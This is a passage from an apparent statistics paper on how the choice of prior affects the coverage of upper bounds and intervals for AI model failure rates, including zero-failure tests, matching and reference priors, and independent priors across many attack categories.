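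In a two-sided interval the two errors cancel. Hartigan showed that equal-tailed intervals have a coverage error of order $1/n$ under essentially any prior, an old result that Berger (2023) calls "astonishing" in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*. Good two-sided coverage in large samples is therefore weak evidence for a particular prior. The prior does make a difference at this order for one-sided bounds, which a certification decision needs. Coverage also depends on the shape of the interval. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* points out that, for a single parameter, an analyst can start from any prior and find some kind of region whose coverage matches its credible level to high order.

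### The matching equation

With nuisance parameters, the condition becomes a partial differential equation. Let $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_p)$ be all the unknowns, $I(\theta)$ their Fisher information matrix, $\eta$ the quantity of interest and $\nabla\eta$ the vector of its derivatives. Define

$$\xi(\theta)=\frac{I(\theta)^{-1}\nabla\eta}{\sqrt{\nabla\eta^{T}\,I(\theta)^{-1}\,\nabla\eta}},$$

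which is the direction in which the data are least informative about $\eta$. The prior matches to order $1/n$ if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\bigl[\pi(\theta)\,\xi_j(\theta)\bigr]=0 .$$

The equation becomes much simpler when the quantity of interest is $\theta_1$ and it is orthogonal to the others, meaning that the entries of $I(\theta)$ linking it to them are zero. It then reduces to

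$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_1}\left[\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\sqrt{I_{11}(\theta)}}\right]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(\theta)=\sqrt{I_{11}(\theta)}\;h(\theta_2,\dots,\theta_p),$$

where $h$ can be any positive function. Matching priors are therefore far from unique, and a prior that matches for one quantity may fail for another.

Reference priors are derived from a different criterion, so they need not solve this equation. They do solve it in the diagonal case with the common prior $\sqrt{f_1f_2\cdots f_p}$, where $I_{11}=f_1g_1$. Since $g_1$ does not involve $\theta_1$, dividing the prior by $\sqrt{f_1g_1}$ leaves nothing that depends on $\theta_1$, as the equation requires. The product of 50 Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors for the suite therefore solves the equation for each category rate.

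If the information does not factor in this way, the algorithm averages the logarithm of the information over the nuisance parameters, and the resulting prior may not solve the equation. Datta and Ghosh (1996), in *On the Invariance of Noninformative Priors*, discuss the reverse reference prior, a variant that swaps the roles of the interest and nuisance parameters. It always matches when the parameters are orthogonal, but may not otherwise. Even when a reference prior matches, another prior may do better. For a gamma distribution with unknown mean and shape, Ghosh shows that the reference prior for the mean satisfies the equation, but a different prior reduces the coverage error further, to order $n^{-3/2}$.

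The two-stage test, where the failure rate $\theta$ is the compliance rate $\gamma$ times the harmful share $\lambda$ of compliant responses, shows what happens when an evaluator uses a prior designed for another quantity. Independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors match for $\gamma$ and for $\lambda$. Putting them into the equation for $\gamma\lambda$ and dividing by the prior gives

$$-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\gamma(1-\gamma\lambda)}}$$

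where there should be zero. Suppose the model complies with 20% of 100 requests and half of its compliant responses are harmful. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate then has about 94.1% coverage, again smoothing over the jumps. The error is small here, but it is on the unsafe side, and it grows as compliance becomes rarer and compliant responses become more harmful. The reference prior for $\theta$ itself solves the equation. To see this, replace $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $\theta$ and the share of non-harmful responses that are compliant. These two are orthogonal, and their information factors.

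### The Neyman–Scott problem

Reference priors succeed most clearly in a problem with one nuisance parameter for every two observations. Suppose a judge scores each of $K$ responses twice on a continuous scale. The two scores for response $i$ are independent and normal with mean $\mu_i$, the quality of that response, and variance $\sigma^2$, which measures the judge's inconsistency. The evaluator wants to estimate $\sigma^2$ and has $2K$ scores for $K+1$ unknowns.

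Write $W=\tfrac12\sum_i(x_{i1}-x_{i2})^2$. Each squared difference has expected value $2\sigma^2$, so each response adds $\sigma^2$ to $W$ on average, and $W/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. With $\bar x_i$ for the average of the two scores, the likelihood is proportional to

$$(\sigma^2)^{-K}\exp\left\{-\frac{W+2\sum_i(\bar x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}.$$

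Maximum likelihood sets every $\mu_i$ to $\bar x_i$ and estimates the variance as $W/(2K)$, which converges to $\sigma^2/2$. This limit is too small because each average lies midway between its two scores, and so is closer to them than the true mean typically is.

The multiparameter Jeffreys prior makes the same mistake. The information matrix is diagonal, with $K$ entries equal to $2/\sigma^2$ for the means and one equal to $K/\sigma^4$ for the variance. The square root of its determinant is proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-K/2-1}$. Integrating out each mean contributes a factor of $\sigma$, so the $K$ means together contribute $(\sigma^2)^{K/2}$. The posterior is

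$$\pi_J(\sigma^2\mid x)\propto(\sigma^2)^{-K-1}e^{-W/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

Its mean is $W/(2(K-1))$, which also converges to half the true variance. The prior depends on the number of responses, and each additional response shifts it further towards small variances.

The reference algorithm starts by holding $\sigma^2$ fixed, which makes the prior for each mean uniform. Integrating out the means leaves a likelihood proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-K/2}e^{-W/(2\sigma^2)}$. This has one unknown and Fisher information $K/(2\sigma^4)$, so the prior for $\sigma^2$ is $1/\sigma^2$ whatever the number of responses. The posterior is

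$$\pi_R(\sigma^2\mid x)\propto(\sigma^2)^{-K/2-1}e^{-W/(2\sigma^2)},$$

and its mean, $W/(K-2)$, converges to $\sigma^2$.

Under the reference posterior, $W/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. It has the same distribution over repeated samples, so the bounds have exact coverage even with one pair of scores. Under the Jeffreys posterior, it has $2K$ degrees of freedom rather than $K$.

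| Pairs of scores | Coverage of the 95% upper bound on $\sigma^2$, Jeffreys prior | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 56% | 95% |
| 20 | 15% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 95% |

This is the best evidence that reference priors can handle many nuisance parameters. The matching equation alone does not explain the success, because any prior of the form $h(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K)/\sigma^2$ satisfies it, including one that places every mean close to the same wrong value. With only two scores per response, that prior would inflate the variance estimate however many responses the evaluator added. The reference prior succeeds because its uniform prior on the means suits a special feature of the problem, that the difference between two scores does not depend on their mean. Subtraction cannot remove the category rates from a suite-wide rate in this way, because the suite-wide rate is their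 average.

### Counts are discrete

Welch and Peers assumed continuous data, but a test of an AI model produces a whole number of failures. In *Coverage properties of one-sided intervals in the discrete case*, Rousseau finds that the coverage of one-sided bounds for such data has no higher-order expansion unless the analyst adds some randomness, because coverage jumps as the true rate crosses each of the few possible bounds. After five responses with no failures, for example, the Jeffreys upper bound is 31%. Coverage is 100% for true rates just below 31% but 84% for rates just above it, because the bound from a test with no failures is then too low.

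Near a 95% upper bound, these jumps in coverage are about $0.103/\sqrt{n\theta(1-\theta)}$. For 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 10%, that is 3.4 percentage points, more than twice the 1.4 points that separated the uniform prior from the Jeffreys prior. Because the jumps shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, the faster convergence of the Jeffreys prior describes the smoothed coverage curve, not coverage at a given true failure rate.

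Rousseau's remedy is a continuity correction that uses uniform random numbers. This restores the expansion, but two evaluators with identical test results could then report different bounds. A developer who narrowly missed a threshold would have a reason to ask for another draw.

### More categories, but no more prompts in each

The theory also assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow. Evaluation suites usually grow by adding new kinds of attack with a few prompts each, which adds unknowns too. *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension* (Clarke and Ghosal, 2010) gives conditions under which the posterior still becomes normal and the Jeffreys prior still maximises the missing information when the number of parameters $p$ grows with the sample size $n$. The proof requires $p$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$ for independent normal means,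 and more slowly than $n^{1/9}$ for multinomial data, such as counts of responses sorted into many kinds.

In Clarke and Ghosal's set-up, one observation would be a list of 50 results, one from each category. Five prompts per category therefore give $n=5$ and $p=50$, and adding a category raises $p$ but not $n$. Ignoring constants, even the milder condition for normal means would require more than $50^3=125{,}000$ prompts per category. These conditions are sufficient, and Clarke and Ghosal do not know whether they can be weakened. They also concern the shape of the posterior, and an interval can have good coverage without a normal posterior, as the exact bounds in the Neyman–Scott problem show. But a suite of this shape is so far outside the conditions that the general theory gives no assurance of coverage.

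For the suite-wide rate the matching equation gives a more specific warning. Suppose there are $K$ categories, all with the same true rate $\theta$, and the prior is a product of Beta(1/2, 1/2) distributions. The left side of the equation, divided by the prior, is

$$\frac{(K-1)(1-2\theta)}{2\sqrt{K\,\theta(1-\theta)}} .$$

This is zero for one category and grows roughly as $\sqrt K$. The prior is probability matching for each category's rate, but its coverage for the average of those rates worsens as categories are added to the suite.

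### Failure rates near zero

An error of order $1/n$ can still be large, because the constant multiplying $1/n$ depends on the true rate. As the failure rate approaches zero, the accuracy of the approximations depends more on $n\theta$, the expected number of failures, than on $n$. At a true rate of 1%, the suite's 250 prompts produce 2.5 failures on average, and the five prompts in one category produce 0.05.

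The normal approximation can fail badly on the transformed scale behind the Welch–Peers result. With five prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, the estimate of $\phi$ is exactly zero 95% of the time and 0.93 nearly all the rest of the time. Under the approximation, it would be roughly normal around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

Skewness adds to the problem, especially for one-sided bounds. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* concentrates on proportions below 20% or above 80%, with insurance audits as one application, and describes one-sided intervals as potentially harder to construct than two-sided ones for this reason. Ghosh's analysis gives a way to measure the skewness. A prior can reduce the coverage error to order $n^{-3/2}$ only if the skewness of the derivative of the log-likelihood is the same at every value of the parameter. For one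 response it is

$$\frac{1-2\theta}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

which is zero at a failure rate of 50% and 9.8 at a rate of 1%. So no prior can achieve the smaller error for failure rates, even after smoothing. A true rate of exactly zero lies outside the theory altogether, because the Fisher information is infinite there.

### Must a credible interval have coverage?

Wasserman argues that coverage matters for credible intervals, which a Bayesian might deny when theory cannot guarantee it in small tests. He imagines a statistician who faces a long series of unrelated problems and must choose between subjective analyses with poor coverage and analyses that ignore subjective input but have good coverage. Wasserman would choose the second and thinks the first would be hard to defend. He defines objective Bayesian inference as Bayesian methods with good frequency properties.

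Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, welcomes coverage as a sanity check but does not consider it necessary. He worries that a guarantee averaged over possible datasets can mislead about the dataset at hand. Berger and colleagues give a simple example in the handbook chapter. Each of two observations is one above or one below an unknown $\theta$, with equal probability. If the observations differ, their average is certainly $\theta$. If they agree, $\theta$ is equally likely to be one above or one below them. A rule that reports the average in the first case and the value one below the observations in the second has 75% coverage, but given the data, its chance of being right is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. With a uniform prior, the posterior gives these same figures.

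Berger also cites a class of problems, identified by Gleser and Hwang, in which any procedure with guaranteed 95% coverage must sometimes return the whole real line. He calls it silly to claim 95% confidence in such an interval. A similar difficulty can arise when an evaluator estimates the ratio of a new AI model's failure rate to an old one's. This ratio has no maximum, because the old model's failure rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. But a test has finitely many possible results. If the upper limit were finite for all of them, one limit would be the largest, and the interval would never contain a true ratio above it. Any procedure with guaranteed coverage must therefore sometimes return an interval with no upper limit.

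In some physics experiments with few events, standard confidence intervals can be empty. Wasserman has proposed using the narrowest intervals that have correct coverage and are always longer than the typical error of the estimate, which rules out empty ones. Berger doubts that any method can both guarantee coverage in those experiments and give sensible answers for every dataset. This conflict hardly arises for a single failure rate with correct labels. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound guarantees coverage, never gives an empty interval, and reaches 100% only when every prompt has produced a failure, but it makes the interval wider than necessary.

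By 2023 Berger had moved closer to Wasserman's position, though with a different standard of accuracy. He argued that even Bayesians should accept what he called the empirical frequentist principle, which says that over many real uses of a method, the average accuracy achieved should be no lower than the average accuracy reported. If a program's intervals have an average reported confidence of 90% but only 70% of them contain the true value, something is wrong with the program. By the law of large numbers, correct coverage at every fixed true value is enough to satisfy the principle, even if the problems have nothing in common. It isn't necessary, though, because overcoverage at some true values can offset undercoverage at others.

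This weaker standard would suit a regulator who could check the intervals against the true failure rates of the systems submitted for approval, but those rates rarely become known. Developers can also influence which systems they submit. If they learn where a bound tends to be too low, they can submit systems with failure rates in that region. Good average coverage over past systems would not protect the regulator against this, but a guarantee of coverage at each fixed rate would still hold.

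## A single failure rate, including zero observed failures

For a single failure rate, we can calculate an interval's coverage directly instead of relying on large-sample theory, which gives little guidance on a test of 50 prompts. If the labels are correct and the evaluator fixed the number of prompts in advance, such a test has only 51 possible results, from 0 to 50 failures. The coverage at any true rate is then the sum of the binomial probabilities of the results whose intervals contain that rate.

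### Coverage as a sum

With 50 prompts, the 95% upper bound from the Jeffreys prior is 3.8% after no failures, 7.6% after one and 10.6% after two, and it rises with each further failure. If the true failure rate is 8%, the bound is too low only when the test produces no failures or one failure. Those results have probabilities of 1.5% and 6.7%, so the coverage is 91.7%.

In general, write $u_k$ for the upper bound after $k$ failures. For a true rate $\theta$ above $u_{i-1}$ and no higher than $u_i$,

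$$C(\theta)=\sum_{k=i}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

As $\theta$ rises through this range, low counts become less probable and coverage increases. Once $\theta$ passes $u_i$, intervals from tests with $i$ failures also exclude $\theta$, and coverage immediately drops by the probability of that count. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*) describe the resulting graph as a saw-tooth. Every method produces this pattern.

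The coverage of a two-sided interval jumps when either end crosses the true rate, and the jumps can be large even in big samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true rate of 0.5% and the interval found in most textbooks. Its coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. After a single failure, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592. The larger sample's interval therefore misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one failure, which has a probability of about 15%.

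### Four standard intervals

The textbook interval is named after Abraham Wald. With $\hat\theta=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\hat\theta\pm z\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}.$$

After no failures, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero, so its coverage approaches zero as the true failure rate does. Textbooks usually restrict it to cases where the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that, even in the limit of large samples, its minimum coverage is no more than 87.5% with a threshold of 5 and 92.6% with a threshold of 10. They conclude that nobody should use it.

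The Wilson interval uses the standard error at the candidate rate instead of at the estimate. It contains every $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}.$$

The interval's coverage stays reasonably close to 95% except when the true failure rate is near 0 or 1. At a true rate of $0.1765/n$, coverage tends to 83.8% as $n$ grows. The interval after one failure starts just above that rate, so the rate is covered only when a test has no failures, and the probability of that tends to $e^{-0.1765}$. This error is at the lower end of the interval, which release decisions do not use.

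The upper Clopper–Pearson limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would. The upper limit equals the 97.5% point of Beta$(k+1,\,n-k)$. The Jeffreys upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta$(k+\tfrac12,\,n-k+\tfrac12)$, which is what the Clopper–Pearson formula gives for half a failure fewer, or for $-\tfrac12$ failures when none were observed. The Jeffreys interval therefore always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

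Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. The Jeffreys interval's coverage, averaged over all true rates with equal weight, is very close to 95% even in small samples. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on a guarantee of at least 95% coverage.

Their recommendation includes a modification to the Jeffreys interval, whose coverage drops sharply near zero because its upper limit after no failures is too small. They replace that limit with $1-0.025^{1/n}$, which raises it from 21.7% to 30.8% for 10 observations, and from 4.9% to 7.1% for 50. They also set the lower limit to zero after one failure. The new zero-failure limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit, so the modified interval no longer uses the Jeffreys prior when there are no failures, which is the case that matters most for safety testing.

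Several statisticians who commented on the article rejected its tolerance for coverage below 95%. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta pointed to less conservative intervals that still guarantee coverage. With 25 observations, the Jeffreys interval was shorter than these by at most 0.025. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so "95%" normally means approximately 95%, and that an interval 8% or 10% longer is a real drawback. Their position is fair for scientific estimates, where an error in either direction does similar harm, but overestimating and underestimating a failure rate have very different consequences in a release decision.

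### No failures in 50 prompts

Suppose a model passes all $n = 50$ prompts and the developer wants a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Let $u_0$ be the bound when there are no failures. A model whose true failure rate is slightly above $u_0$ passes every prompt with probability about $(1-u_0)^n$, and the bound is then too low. Coverage for such a model is therefore about $1-(1-u_0)^n$, assuming the bounds after one or more failures are above its true rate.

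| Method | Upper bound after no failures in 50 | Coverage just above that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | near 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 3.8% | 85.2% |
| Mid-p | 4.5% | 90.0% |
| Wilson | 5.1% | 92.8% |
| Uniform prior | 5.7% | 94.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.8% | 95.0% |

The mid-p method is a variant of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Garthwaite and colleagues prove that, among sensible methods that do not use random numbers, its one-sided coverage is as close as possible to 95% at every true rate. But this criterion treats coverage of 90% and 100% as equally good. The method's zero-failure upper bound is the rate at which a clean test has a 10% probability. Including that rate in the zero-failure interval gives 100% coverage there, and excluding it gives 90%, so the criterion favors neither choice.

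The formula in the last column also shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound after zero failures, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, is the lowest that any method can give while guaranteeing 95% coverage without adding random numbers. If $u_0$ were any smaller, a model with a true rate just above $u_0$ would have zero failures more than 5% of the time, and each time the bound would be below the true rate.

### How low the Jeffreys bound goes

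A larger test does not make the dip in Jeffreys coverage shallower. To see why, let $\lambda=n\theta$ be the expected number of failures. When $n$ is large and $\theta$ small, the count has approximately a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no failures is $e^{-\lambda}$. The Jeffreys prior for $\theta$ is close to $\theta^{-1/2}$ near zero, so after a clean test the posterior for $\lambda$ is

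$$\pi(\lambda\mid k=0)\propto\lambda^{-1/2}e^{-\lambda}.$$

After zero failures in $n$ trials, the Jeffreys posterior for $\lambda = np$, where $p$ is the failure rate, is approximately the distribution of $Z^2/2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Since $|Z|$ is below 1.96 with 95% probability, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is $1.96^2/2=1.92$, and the bound on the failure rate is about $1.92/n$. A model with a true rate just above this bound has a 14.7% chance ($e^{-1.92}$) of showing no failures, in which case the interval misses the true rate. Coverage at that rate is therefore 85.3%.

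The same calculation gives smaller dips for higher failure counts, with coverage falling to 90.1% just above the bound for one failure and 91.4% just above the bound for two. Coverage is therefore lowest just above the bound for zero failures, at about 84% with 5 prompts and 85.2% with 50, and this minimum approaches 85.3% as the test grows. At any fixed true rate, coverage still eventually settles near 95%, as the theory predicts, because the dip moves towards zero. But a developer who runs a larger test usually wants to support a claim about a lower failure rate, and the dip moves to lower rates too.

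Coverage remains below 95% for true rates between about $1.92/n$ and $3/n$, or from 3.8% to 5.8% with 50 prompts. This shortfall is easy to miss when coverage is averaged over many true rates. Garthwaite and colleagues report that the Jeffreys upper bound for 50 observations has average coverage of 94.8% over all true rates above its zero-failure bound. The same can happen in simulations that draw true rates at random.

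The choice of prior affects how many responses a developer must test to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The Jeffreys bound requires 191 responses with no failures, while Clopper–Pearson requires 299, the figure that Kaur also gives. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass the shorter test 14.7% of the time and the longer one 5.0% of the time.

### Why the uniform prior does better here

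After a clean test, the uniform prior gives a Beta$(1,\,n+1)$ posterior. Its 95% point satisfies $(1-u_0)^{n+1}=0.05$, so

$$u_0=1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more prompt. When the true failure rate is just above this bound, coverage is $1-0.05^{n/(n+1)}$, which is 91.8% for 5 prompts and 94.7% for 50, and approaches 95% as the number of prompts grows.

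The agreement also holds when a test has failures. In the Poisson limit, the uniform prior's upper bound after $k$ failures is the value of $\lambda$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is 5%, which is also how the Clopper–Pearson bound is defined. When failures are rare and the test is reasonably large, the uniform prior therefore gives nearly the same upper bounds as Clopper–Pearson, which has guaranteed coverage.

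Medical statisticians call the zero-failure case the Rule of Three because $3/n$ approximates the bound well. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) trace the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and show that, among common default priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner conform to the rule. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl considers results that fall into several categories. He argues that two proposed objective priors, including a reference prior for the rate of one particular category, are inadequate when some counts are zero, and that the uniform prior is good enough.

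The uniform prior is not neutral in general. Bernardo warns that flat priors often hide assumptions strong enough to dominate an analysis, and here the hidden assumption is that high failure rates are common. The prior pulls estimates towards 50%, which helps upper bounds keep their coverage only when the true failure rate is low. With 50 prompts, the uniform prior's upper bound covers a true failure rate just above 99.3% only about 70% of the time. This hardly matters for release decisions, but it would matter to someone who used the same bound for the success rate of a reliable system.

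### Two-sided intervals reverse the ranking

For two-sided intervals at low failure rates, the Jeffreys prior usually does better than the uniform prior. These are the exact values for 50 prompts at the 95% level, with equal-tailed two-sided intervals.

| True failure rate | Upper bound, Jeffreys | Upper bound, uniform | Two-sided, Jeffreys | Two-sided, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 81.8% |
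| 1% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| 4% | 87.0% | 100% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.5% | 96.2% |

The uniform prior's weakness is that it can set the lower end of the interval too high. After one failure in 50, its two-sided interval starts at 0.48%, so it excludes a true rate of 0.4%. The Jeffreys interval starts at 0.22% and includes that rate. An evaluator who wants to show that a model fails at least some of the time has good reason to prefer the Jeffreys prior.

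At a true failure rate of 4%, the two-sided Jeffreys interval has 98.6% coverage and the one-sided Jeffreys bound has 87.0%, although both come from the same posterior. When a test shows no failures, the two-sided interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior above it, so it extends to 4.9% and includes the true rate. The one-sided bound leaves 5% above it, which puts it at 3.8%, below the true rate. Coverage of the two-sided interval also dips when the true rate is just above 4.9%, and Brown and colleagues corrected that dip.

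In the Wilson interval, as in two-sided Bayesian intervals, errors at the two ends cancel. Garthwaite and colleagues show that the Wilson upper bounds overcover at low true rates and undercover at high ones, while the lower bounds do the reverse, so coverage looks better when both ends are counted together. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation in their reply to the commentators. They take no firm position on whether a two-sided method should also be accurate at each end, but suggest that perhaps it should if people will use the limits one at a time.

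The Jeffreys prior is a matching prior, so it meets the large-sample version of that requirement, but only for smoothed coverage, and the smoothing removes dips such as the one after zero failures. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* reports exact one-sided coverage for samples of 30 and finds that the Jeffreys method's coverage drops sharply when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. Two methods that correct for skewness performed best overall, but their minimum coverage was still only about 88% and 90%. Clopper–Pearson was the only method whose coverage never fell below 95%.

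A developer could therefore cite a well-known recommendation for the Jeffreys interval to justify a one-sided Jeffreys bound after a test with no failures, but the recommendation would not support that bound. It concerns two-sided intervals, and its source replaces the Jeffreys limit when no failures are observed.

### Priors based on real knowledge

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an analysis cannot be objective when its result is this sensitive to the choice of default prior. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 95% upper bound on the risk is 1.8% under the uniform prior, but a Beta$(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ prior with a small enough $\epsilon$ can again push it as close to zero as the analyst likes. Symmetric priors also give a 50% probability to a risk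 above one half, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent.

They propose basing the prior on what doctors already know. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that mean and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both conditions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the Rule of Three's 1.8%.

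If the new agent is exactly as risky as the old one, this bound has only 22% coverage. There is a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients will have a reaction, and the bound of 0.11% will then be below the true risk of 0.15%. The fitted prior puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, even though the two stated beliefs look modest. An evaluator who based a prior for a new AI model on its predecessor's failure rate could make the same mistake, and would be most likely to understate the failure rate if the new model were no safer than the old one.

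A prior can also err by giving too little weight to low rates. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, calculate coverage for a prior that makes the log-odds of the rate standard normal, which puts 95% of the prior's weight on rates between 12% and 88%. Averaged equally over true rates from 0% to 100%, its two-sided 95% intervals have 81% coverage with 5 observations and 88% with 50. Coverage reaches 95% only for true rates between roughly 25% and 75%, and for true rates near zero the intervals start too high.

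Winkler and colleagues show that a conservative bound can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the probability that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false positive rate. Using the "conservative" upper bound from the Rule of Three gave a probability of 1.8%. Using the mean of their posterior gave 5.3%, because a lower false positive rate makes it more likely that a baby who tests positive has the disorder. They recommend reporting the whole posterior, so that later users can choose the summary their own calculation needs. The same problem can arise with an AI judge. If evaluators use an upper bound on the judge's false positive rate, they attribute more of the flagged responses to the judge's mistakes, which lowers the estimated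 failure rate of the model under test.

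## Many categories with independent priors

The simplest way to analyse an evaluation suite is to treat each category as a separate test. For the suite of 50 attack categories with 5 prompts each, the evaluator gives each category's failure rate an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. The product of these priors is the reference prior whichever category is of interest, and it is a matching prior for each category's rate. If the model passes all 250 prompts, each rate has a Beta(1/2, 11/2) posterior, with a mean of 8.3% and a 95% upper bound of 31%, which is reasonable uncertainty after five prompts.

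The problem arises when the evaluator averages the categories. The suite-wide rate $\Theta$ also has a posterior mean of 8.3%, but its posterior is narrow because 50 independent uncertainties largely cancel. The standard deviation is 10.4 percentage points for one category and $10.4/\sqrt{50}$, or 1.5 points, for the average. The 95% interval for $\Theta$ runs from 5.6% to 11.4%. If the true suite-wide rate were 5.6%, the bottom of this interval, the model would have had less than one chance in a million of passing every prompt.

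Adding categories with no failures makes the result more absurd. The last column below gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for all the prompts treated as one test. When there are zero failures, this bound remains valid even if the failure rates differ between categories.

| Categories, each with 5 clean prompts | 95% interval for $\Theta$, independent priors | 95% upper bound, independent priors | 95% upper bound, prompts pooled |
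|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% to 15.7% | 14.3% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 5.6% to 11.4% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 6.9% to 9.8% | 9.6% | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% to 9.0% | 8.9% | 0.06% |

### Half a failure in every category

A Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as one extra prompt that counts as half a failure. Fifty such priors add 50 invented prompts with 25 failures among them. If the real test produces $S$ failures, the posterior mean of $\Theta$ is

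$$\frac{S+25}{250+50}.$$

The invented failures outnumber the real ones unless the model fails on more than a tenth of the prompts.

The same prior is much more informative about the average rate than about the rate in any single category. One Beta(1/2, 1/2) rate has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, but the average of 50 independent rates has a standard deviation of only 5 points. Before the test, the evaluator is therefore about 95% sure that the suite-wide rate lies between 40% and 60%, and gives a rate below 1% a probability of about $10^{-45}$. These unintended beliefs follow from assuming that the category rates are unrelated, so that low rates in 49 categories would be no reason to expect a low rate in the fiftieth.

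The interval for $\Theta$ still has exact average coverage over the prior, as the theorem requires. But the average is over suites where some categories almost always fail, others almost never fail, and about half of all prompts produce failures.

### Coverage tends to zero

The general result needs only the mean and variance of a Beta distribution. With $n$ prompts in each of $K$ categories, the posterior mean of the suite-wide rate is

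$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{k_i+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

The expected value of $k_i$ is $n\theta_i$. By the law of large numbers, the posterior mean therefore settles, as $K$ grows with $n$ fixed, on

$$\frac{n\Theta+\tfrac12}{n+1}=\Theta+\frac{\tfrac12-\Theta}{n+1}.$$

The posterior variance of each category rate is at most $1/(4(n+2))$, so the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K(n+2))$, which goes to zero as $K$ grows. Unless $\Theta$ is 1/2, the interval shrinks around the wrong value and its coverage tends to zero, so the estimate is inconsistent.

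With 50 categories of 5 prompts, the lower end of the two-sided interval is 5.6% when there are no failures, and any failure raises it. Coverage is therefore zero for every suite-wide rate below 5.6%, however the failures are spread over the categories.

The upper bound has the opposite problem at low rates. It covers every rate below 10.9%, so it is safe, but it is nearly useless because with five prompts per category it can't fall below 8.3%, however many clean categories there are. To support a claim that the suite-wide rate is below 1%, a developer would need at least 50 prompts in every category, even with thousands of categories. At rates above 50%, which successful attacks can reach, the upper bound becomes dangerous. If attacks succeed 80% of the time in each of the 50 categories, the posterior centres on 75%, and the 95% upper bound covers the true rate only about a quarter of the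 time.

Adding prompts to each category improves coverage slowly. At low rates, the error in the posterior mean is about $1/(2n)$ and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\Theta/(nK)}$, so the error is negligible only if the expected number of failures per category, $n\Theta$, is much larger than $K/4$. With 50 categories, 1,000 prompts in each (50,000 in total) and a true rate of 1%, the two-sided 95% interval still has only about 80% coverage.

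### Why another proper prior does not help

The uniform prior, which gave good upper bounds for a single rate, does worse here. It adds one failure and one success to each category, and after a test with no failures the interval for $\Theta$ is 11.0% to 17.9%. More generally, independent Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ priors make the posterior concentrate around $(n\Theta+\alpha)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$, which equals $\Theta$ only if the prior mean does.

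No proper prior avoids this problem for all true rates. For the average to converge to the right value whatever the category rates are, the posterior mean in each category must be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests. The only unbiased estimate from a binomial count is $k/n$, which is zero after a clean test. But a posterior for a rate can have a mean of zero only if it puts all its probability on zero. Any prior that leaves some doubt about a category after five clean responses will therefore make the suite average converge to the wrong value for some true rates.

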